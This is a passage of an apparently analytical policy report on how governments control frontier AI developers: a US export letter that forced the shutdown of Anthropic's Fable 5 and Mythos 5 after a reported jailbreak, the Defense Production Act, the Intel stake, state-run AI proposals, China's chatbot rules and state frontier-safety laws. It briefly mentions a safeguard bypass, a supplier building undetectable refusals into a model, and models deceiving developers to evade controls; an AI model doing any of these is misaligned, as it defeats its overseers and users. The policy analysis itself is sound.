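Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a more general control once it has worked out which technical features make a model dangerous. The control would go in a temporary category for items not yet on the permanent list. Other developers would then know in advance whether their models were likely to need a licence.

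### Whether using a model is an export

Both legal grounds depend on Anthropic exporting something when a foreigner uses its model. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and a user of Fable 5 receives none of these in the ordinary sense. The user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

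Commerce had long taken a similar view. According to Mayer Brown, its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 consistently held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. By this reasoning, a foreign firm can do its accounts with a program on an American server without the program being exported. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote, and companies had relied on them widely.

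An agency can change its interpretation of the law, but courts generally expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons. The Remote Access Security Act also weakens Commerce's position, because the bill's supporters apparently thought the department lacked power over remote access. The bill does not settle the question, though, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

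Commerce's best argument may be that a chatbot, unlike an accounting program, could export technology through its answers. If an American engineer emails a foreigner instructions for making a controlled machine part, the email is an export of technology, and an AI model that writes the same instructions could have the same effect. But that would make the answer the export, and most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with controlled goods. The law defines technology as what is needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify any item the models were needed for.

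The written law on weights is clearer. The AI Diffusion Rule created a category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models and required a licence to export them anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, but National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the text was still in the regulations, so the department could start enforcing it without writing anything new.

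Under 4E091, a company would have needed a licence to copy closed weights to a server in Mumbai. The rule would have done little to stop foreigners from using Fable 5, however, because a programmer in Mumbai could have typed questions to a server in Virginia without receiving the weights.

| What a foreigner receives | Position under US export law |
|---|---|
| The weights of an advanced closed model | Licence required under a rule that Commerce said it would not enforce |
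| Use of a model on an American server | Not an export under the older opinions, but an export according to the June letter |
| An answer explaining how to make a controlled item | Could count as technology |
| Weights that anyone can download | Generally outside the controls |

The November 2026 rule on remote computing doesn't settle the matter, because it regulates the supply of chips to data centres, not conversations with a model.

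### The case for acting within days

Commerce didn't explain itself publicly, so the argument for acting quickly has to be inferred from the circumstances. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public, is the same model with safeguards. If those safeguards were failing, attackers could have exploited the model while officials checked the evidence. Waiting therefore risked harm that can't be undone, such as the theft of a hospital's records, whereas Commerce can withdraw a restriction later.

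Officials also had few alternatives to an export letter. No federal statute let an agency suspend an AI model, and an ordinary rulemaking would have taken months, while a letter could take effect the same afternoon.

Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence, writing on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the shutdown took little away from attackers, who could have used other models.

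Anthropic also objected more broadly to the standard that one narrow jailbreak justifies recalling a model. It thinks no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it argued that no company could release a new model under that standard.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in these conclusions. But a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos also wrote in an open letter, quoted by Steptoe, that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though a statement from CAISI itself would be stronger evidence.

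The lifting of the controls is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the danger was always small, but also with a real danger that the company then fixed, so it doesn't show who was right.

Whether the immediate order was defensible depends largely on what happened in the hours before the letter. Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks on the June order and had let them test the model, so the officials knew whom to call. The House members asked whether anyone had first requested a voluntary pause. If Anthropic had refused one, an immediate order would be much easier to defend.

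The order was also badly matched to the danger. A way past Fable 5's safeguards would be as useful to a criminal in Texas as to one in Romania, but export law could stop only the one in Romania. Anthropic's total shutdown stopped both, although Commerce had not ordered it and perhaps lacked the power to.

### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the method in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier works in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests from customers doing ordinary programming.

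Anthropic made several promises to the government as well:

- earlier and wider access to important new models and their safeguards before release, with Anthropic staff working alongside the government's evaluators
- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- its reports on attackers, before it publishes them
- computing power for the government's own tests and research.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments in exchange for having the controls lifted. Anthropic describes these commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. Both accounts could be accurate, because even a company that already wanted to work with the government would have offered more while its best product was offline.

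Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale could shorten the next dispute, but the companies designing it have a reason to set a high bar for serious jailbreaks.

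HSF Kramer concludes that cooperating with the government may work better than suing it. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks, while its lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation have lasted for months. But the company had also cooperated before the launch and received the letter anyway. Because Anthropic chose not to sue, only one of its customers has challenged Commerce's reading of the law.

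### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the United States in the federal court in Washington on 23 June over the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of the company's programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

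"Existential" seems too strong, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, and Anthropic's older models remained available. Legion's better point was that AI competitors move quickly, so a company can't recover lost weeks by winning a case a year later.

Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion may have taken this approach because ECRA rules out the usual way of challenging an agency's decision. A plaintiff has to show that Commerce had no power to act or that it broke some other law, and showing that the department gave poor reasons isn't enough.

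The court never ruled on the question because Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling, but they need a plaintiff who wants to continue. A short-lived order that its target obeys may therefore escape review even if it is unlawful.

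### Customers, allies and Chinese alternatives

The shutdown also cut off people working to make the models safer. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities suffered. The partial exemption of 26 June helped American organisations first.

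At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France raised the problem at a lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it.

The Trump administration was trying to increase those sales through a programme that offered selected exporters of American AI faster licence reviews and better access to federal credit. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) quotes an unnamed technology industry source who said foreign customers would now "have a harder time committing to purchasing US-made AI". The source had an interest in fewer controls, but Macron's reaction makes the prediction more believable.

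Foreign customers who want an alternative will mostly find Chinese models. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 these handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. That figure doesn't show that the June order drove customers away, because Chinese models were already spreading quickly and OpenRouter's users are not typical of all buyers. Large companies often deal directly with the company that makes a model.

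CAISI judged in July that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good overall as an American model released six months earlier. So a foreign company that switches to it might give up around six months of progress for a model that Washington can't turn off. The company would take on other risks, including possible violations of American export law if it has business in the United States. A bank that needs its software to work every day might still find the exchange attractive.

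The letter of 12 June may also have affected companies that never received such a letter. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later at the government's request. The House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had sent or planned to send similar letters to other developers. Outsiders can't easily find out, because a privately owned company, unlike Nvidia, may not have to warn investors publicly.

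### Why Commerce cannot recall published weights

Anthropic could obey the order because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can download the weights, copy them to another website and run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer.

If Commerce had sent its letter three days after a company published such a model, the company could have deleted its own copy and asked websites to remove theirs. But it could not have deleted the copies already on private computers, many of them in countries where Commerce has no authority.

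The fix that ended the Fable 5 dispute, a classifier Anthropic added between the user and the model, would not have worked for a downloadable model either. People who run a downloaded model can leave out the classifier, and they can often retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Export law generally excludes information and software that anyone can obtain freely, and the 2025 rule on weights covered only closed models. The practical reason, according to Reddie, is that nobody can contain weights once they are public.

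The Commerce Department could try to stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights. That might work in practice, but the developer could argue that the government was censoring speech. In disputes over encryption in the 1990s and 2000, federal courts treated source code as speech that the First Amendment protects. It is harder to say whether the First Amendment also protects weights, which are billions of numbers that people can't read as they can source code.

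Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, are harder for the US to control. The 2025 rule is written to cover even closed weights that a foreign company trains abroad, if the data centre was built around American chips. But a developer in Beijing has little reason to seek a US licence, and the rule stops applying once the weights are public.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. One such point is the supply of chips, which a developer needs before it has any weights to publish. Controls on chips can make the next model slower or more expensive to train, but they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

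## Compelled supply, state ownership and state direction

Export controls and blacklists stop a company from supplying certain customers. A government can also force a company to supply the state, buy part of the company, or steer a whole industry with permits and money. In February 2026 the United States threatened to force Anthropic to supply it, six months after buying a stake in the chipmaker Intel. China relies mainly on permits and money, and its developers decide more for themselves than outsiders often assume.

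### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. Three of its powers matter for AI.

The first is the priority order. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may require a company to accept and perform defence contracts ahead of its other work. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chipmaker's guide to the system, says that an order rated DO comes before all unrated orders, a DX order comes before both, and the earlier of two equally rated orders comes first. A cloud company with a DX order for computing time would therefore have to fill it before serving any commercial customer, including an AI developer in the middle of a training run.

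Allocation goes further, because it lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but has otherwise barely used it, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Before using either power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence. An order to a single AI company might not trigger that requirement.

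The president can also demand information from "any person" when he needs it to administer the Act. Refusing can bring up to a year in prison, but the maximum fine is only $10,000. A bill to renew the Act would raise the fine to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is still very little for a frontier developer.

President Biden used the information power in his October 2023 order on AI. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the results of safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter and estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file them. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

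The reporting duty didn't let officials delay or change a model. Republicans still called it overreach, and critics had a reasonable legal objection, because Congress wrote the information power to help the government manage industrial supply. But the duty let the government learn what developers were building without having to decide whether any model was safe.

### Whether the Act could change a model

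Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic over the company's contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A senior defence official said the aim would be to make the company adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). That could mean supplying the existing Claude model without the contract limits, or retraining Claude to stop refusing requests.

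Removing the contract limits would be easier to defend legally. The government could argue that the model's weights and abilities would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. The company had relaxed many other terms for the Pentagon, which suggests that terms can change without creating a new product, but it had kept these two limits in every version.

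The Commerce Department's regulations help Anthropic a little. A company may reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation power arguably favours the government, because it expressly covers the conditions on which a company provides a service. Courts have had few chances to decide how far that power extends.

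Forced retraining looks much more like an order for a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them demand products a company doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replied that if Congress had wanted this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of broad powers that presidents claim under vague statutes, and used that reasoning against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

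The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused to order this, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI had relied on a general statute about court orders, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case under an Act that explicitly authorises compulsion. But it would also face a First Amendment argument that the courts did not resolve in Apple's case. If a developer expresses its values through training, an order to remove them may be compelled speech.

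Even a lawful order might not produce a good military model. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so researchers who objected could resign. Officials would depend on the remaining researchers to retrain the model properly, and would struggle to tell whether they had. The Pentagon later defended excluding Anthropic by arguing that a reluctant supplier might build in undetectable refusals. Forcing the same supplier to retrain its model would increase that danger.

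If Hegseth had issued the order, Anthropic would probably have obeyed under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and within days asked a court to suspend it. He may have hoped the threat alone would be enough. Amodei refused anyway, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since the order would have treated Claude as essential to national defence and the designation treated it as a danger.

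The threat also led Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim to warn that using the Act "to extort American companies" would destroy the bipartisan support that sustains it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Act needs that support because it must be renewed regularly.

### The Act's expiry on 11 December 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress extends it, and the latest extension is short. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A temporary spending law then moved it to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

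If Congress does nothing by then, the president loses the powers over priorities, allocation and information. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the more recent in October and November 2025.

The DPA Modernization Act would renew the powers until September 2031. It passed the House Financial Services Committee by 41 votes to 0 in April. It would let the president use the priority and allocation powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would have made the threat against Anthropic harder to carry out, but not impossible, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and often do.

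Supporters offered the bill in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, according to a text published by the House Rules Committee (2026). In mid-November Congress still had to settle the final defence bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called that bill's future uncertain. Another short extension may be easier to pass than a reform.

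### The government's stake in Intel

On 22 August 2025 Intel, the largest American company that both designs and makes advanced processors, announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million of its shares. The government paid $20.47 a share, or about $8.9 billion, for 9.9% of the company. The shares closed at $24.80 that day, and at that price the stake was worth about $10.7 billion.

The government funded the investment with subsidies it had already promised: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

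The government has little formal power over Intel. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant, a right to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's share of its own chip manufacturing business falls below 51%. A sale of that business would therefore dilute Intel's other shareholders, which gives the board a reason not to sell. David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, said he expected the warrant to expire unused.

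The government gave up some control in the new agreement. The original grant paid Intel as it met milestones for its factories. The new agreement removed the milestones and paid the $5.7 billion sooner, though it kept restrictions on using the money for dividends and share buybacks. Officials who want a company to build something may get more from a grant with conditions than from shares with almost none.

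A president can put heavy pressure on a company without the government owning any of it. The most forceful intervention at Intel came before the purchase, when Trump demanded on 7 August that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later, had agreed to the deal by 22 August, and kept his job.

Influence after the purchase is harder to identify. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and develop chips with it. Jensen Huang said the administration had no involvement. He may well be right, but Nvidia needs export licences from the Commerce Department, which holds the Intel shares, so it had a reason to help Intel even if no one asked it to. Intel warned investors that the government's stake could hurt its sales abroad, which made up 76% of its revenue in 2024.

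The Pentagon has made similar investments. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company, using a part of the Defense Production Act that doesn't explicitly mention buying shares. The bill to renew the Act would keep stakes bought under it below 15% and require officials to sell them as soon as commercially feasible. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reports that a Senate panel has also proposed an oversight board and regular briefings for Pentagon investments. Neither proposal would cover the Intel stake, which the Commerce Department holds under a different law.

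If the government took a similar stake in a frontier developer, it would learn little about the developer's models, since the Intel deal included no special right to information. It would also have a financial interest in a company whose products it tests and whose rivals it regulates.

### Proposals for a state-run frontier project

Some writers think the government should, or will, run frontier AI development itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that a technology with such military power belongs under a democratic chain of command. He expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its main contractors than to outright seizure of the labs.

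The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in its 2024 annual report and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its goal would be to develop AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task, and to do so before China. The commission wanted long-term contracts for developers and cloud companies, and a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, for the AI supply chain. The programme would not have required state ownership.

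*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, proposes that the government build and operate its own models alongside private ones, because a state that depends on a few suppliers has to accept their prices and priorities. A public developer would also give officials technical knowledge, which might help them regulate private developers. It would cost far less than taking over the private labs, but it might never match them.

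One objection to a single state project is that it would concentrate power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), tentatively concluded that merging the leading efforts would be a mistake, mainly for this reason. At present, competitors and the government can both check a developer that abuses its position. A government that ran the only project would face neither check.

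China's likely response is another problem. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would not accept a US race for decisive superiority and might sabotage the project. Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that private labs are already racing, with worse security. That is a good reason to require better security, but Congress could do so without nationalizing the labs.

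Money and law are also obstacles. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Buying Anthropic alone at its reported valuation could cost most of the $1.1 trillion the Pentagon requested in ordinary funding for 2027. The president couldn't take the company on his own authority either. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no power to seize steel mills without Congress's approval, even in wartime. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

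A state project would also need the labs' researchers, who could leave. The Manhattan Project recruited scientists during a world war for a definite goal. AI researchers can earn far more than the government pays, and many have strong views about military work.

### How China directs its developers

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. They apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, this requirement covers most general chatbots.

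A developer first tests its own model and submits the results, with information about its training data, to the provincial branch of the CAC. Officials there review the file and may test the model themselves before the national office makes the final decision. Chinese law calls this a filing, but it works much like a licence because a developer can't launch without completing it. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services. A company that builds its product on a registered model follows a simpler local procedure.

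A 2024 technical standard sets out what the developer must test. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

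The Chinese procedure is stricter than the American one, but its tests mostly measure what a chatbot will say on sensitive subjects. Officials learn much less from them about whether the chatbot can hack a bank or help make a pathogen, which the June 2026 American order and CAISI's tests were meant to find out.

The government has since added rules for services that imitate human personalities or relationships. The CAC's December 2025 draft required these services to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A person would have to take over if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. Services with more than a million registered users would need a security assessment. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. California also requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks, so not all such requirements are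 unique to authoritarian governments.

The state also funds the industry. In January 2025 government-backed investors created a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI fund, and local governments subsidise computing power. Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng and colleagues found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024) that government funds tended to back companies with weaker early signs of success than those private investors chose. The government-backed companies then improved faster, and private investment often followed. This is some evidence that officials can find promising companies that private investors miss, though state backing may itself have helped the companies grow.

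Chinese developers have some influence over the rules they must follow. The 2023 rules became much looser between the draft and the final version. The draft made developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, while the final text only asked them to take effective measures to improve it. Officials also exempted research and products not offered to the public. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, describes how academics, companies and competing agencies all influence such rules.

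Companies also make many important technical and commercial decisions themselves. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, which paid for the research behind its best-known models, and DeepSeek chose to publish their weights. It also returned to Nvidia's chips although officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's, according to the *Financial Times*.

That freedom depends on the government's continued tolerance. In 2021 a company linked to the CAC bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government owns almost 10% of Intel but has no director, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to the power it brings. Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese technology policy swings between leniency and sudden crackdowns, partly because few institutions can restrain regulators before they go too far. Beijing is currently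 lenient with developers because it wants them to compete with American ones.

### What the state gains, what it must know and who can check it

| | What the state gains | What officials must know | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled supply | Quick access to a product or computing power | What they need and whether the company can provide it | Courts, usually after the company has obeyed, and Congress when the Act expires |
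| Part ownership, as at Intel | A share of the profits, and votes if the deal includes them | When the company's interests differ from the public's | Congress, and other shareholders who sue |
| A state-run project | Control over what is built and who uses it | How to develop frontier AI | Congress and the courts, if secrecy allows |
| China's system | Control over public services and influence over investment | Which content is dangerous and which technologies will succeed | Mainly higher officials and the Communist Party |

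Priority orders require less knowledge than the other powers, as long as officials use them to buy something that already exists. Officials need to know much more to change the product. The knowledge required also depends on the task in China, where officials can judge a chatbot's answer about politics far more reliably than they can judge whether Huawei's chips are ready to train a frontier model.

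Chinese companies can still resist bad technical advice, as DeepSeek did, but they have little chance of defeating a political decision in court. American companies have a much better chance, although Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon shows that a lawsuit can take months and succeed only in part.

Congress has more control over compelled supply than over state ownership. It can end the president's powers under the Defense Production Act by letting them expire. But Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto, to make the government sell its Intel shares.

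## Legislated duties for frontier developers

A statute binds frontier developers whether or not they agree to it, unlike the White House Accord or the June testing scheme. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws covering the most capable models. Congress had not, and much of the debate in Washington was about whether a federal law should replace the state ones.

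### How a frontier statute works

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its structure. The California law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

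1. It publishes a "frontier AI framework" describing how it tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, and how it protects unreleased weights. It reviews the framework every year and publishes a justification for any important change within 30 days.
2. By the day it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them.
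3. About every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.
4. It reports a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
5. It lets employees who work on these risks report dangers to the authorities without punishment, and gives them an anonymous channel inside the company.

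If the developer fails to provide a required document or report, misleads the public about its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

California's SB 53 leaves safety standards to the companies. Each company decides in its own framework what to test for and which results would stop a release, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. A vague framework is therefore legally safer than a demanding one. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

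The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that counts only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

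Because the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report to California. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators had limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Smaller developers that cross the computation threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the penalty section applies only to large developers. The act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a Pentagon agreement could override part of it.

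### The European and state laws compared

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, inform businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Developers can't avoid these extra duties by publishing a model's weights, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

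The state laws are much closer to one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to all three. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident and created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, reported a 72-hour deadline and penalties of up to $3 million for Illinois, but cautioned that details needed checking against the bill.

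| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All providers; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | As in California | Closely follows California |
| Main duties | Documentation and copyright; for systemic risk, testing, mitigation and security | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model | Similar to California | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit |
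| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Reportedly 72 hours |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | New state office; attorney general | Independent auditor; attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Reportedly $3m per violation |
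| In force | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits January 2028 |

The European and Californian rules differ most in who decides whether a precaution is good enough. The European Commission can test a model itself and demand that the developer reduce a risk, even if the developer has kept all its promises, while California mostly has to accept the framework the company wrote.

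Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote through a public consultation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way.

### Independent audits and who may carry them out

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to outside verification. The audits won't begin until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Tech Jack Solutions doubts that enough qualified auditors exist,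 so the delay may be useful.

An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, or also judge whether the promises were good enough. Suppose a company promises to test whether each of its models can help someone make pathogens. An auditor checking only compliance asks whether the company ran the test, while one judging adequacy also asks whether the test would have caught a dangerous model. Judging adequacy requires more expertise and leaves more room for disagreement, but without it a company with a useless framework can pass an audit.

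The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to hire a compliance auditor every year. Developers could pay the auditor a fee, but neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The largest developers would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

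An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the organisation a reason to be strict even though the developer pays it. But under the bill, a model is acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about that, since nobody knows how to estimate either one reliably.

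California legislators tried other approaches in two bills from the 2025–2026 session, SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence if someone sued them over an injury. Certification was voluntary, so developers would have joined for the legal protection, but a weak certificate could have left an injured person with no one to sue. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and would have let people report misconduct. Legislators amended both bills, so these early versions are better evidence of the available options than of the final texts.

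### How coverage thresholds become outdated

Legislators can't list dangerous models in advance, so they use training computation or money as a proxy for danger. A computation threshold goes out of date because developers use more computation every year and also learn to get the same ability from less. As computation use grows, ordinary models eventually cross a line that only frontier models used to reach.

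Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, because 2^(27/8) is roughly 10. A developer could then build an equally capable model without being subject to any of the state laws.

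DeepSeek's V3 model from December 2024 was below these thresholds. A standard estimate of the computation used to train it is six operations times the 37 billion parameters in use times the 14.8 trillion word fragments in the training data, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the states'.

Revenue tests spare small companies the paperwork, but they measure sales rather than danger. Under SB 53, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has nothing yet to sell is not a "large" developer, no matter what model it is training. New York originally defined large developers by computation but switched to California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Inflation and the industry's growth will push more companies past that threshold each year, including some whose models are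 no more dangerous than before.

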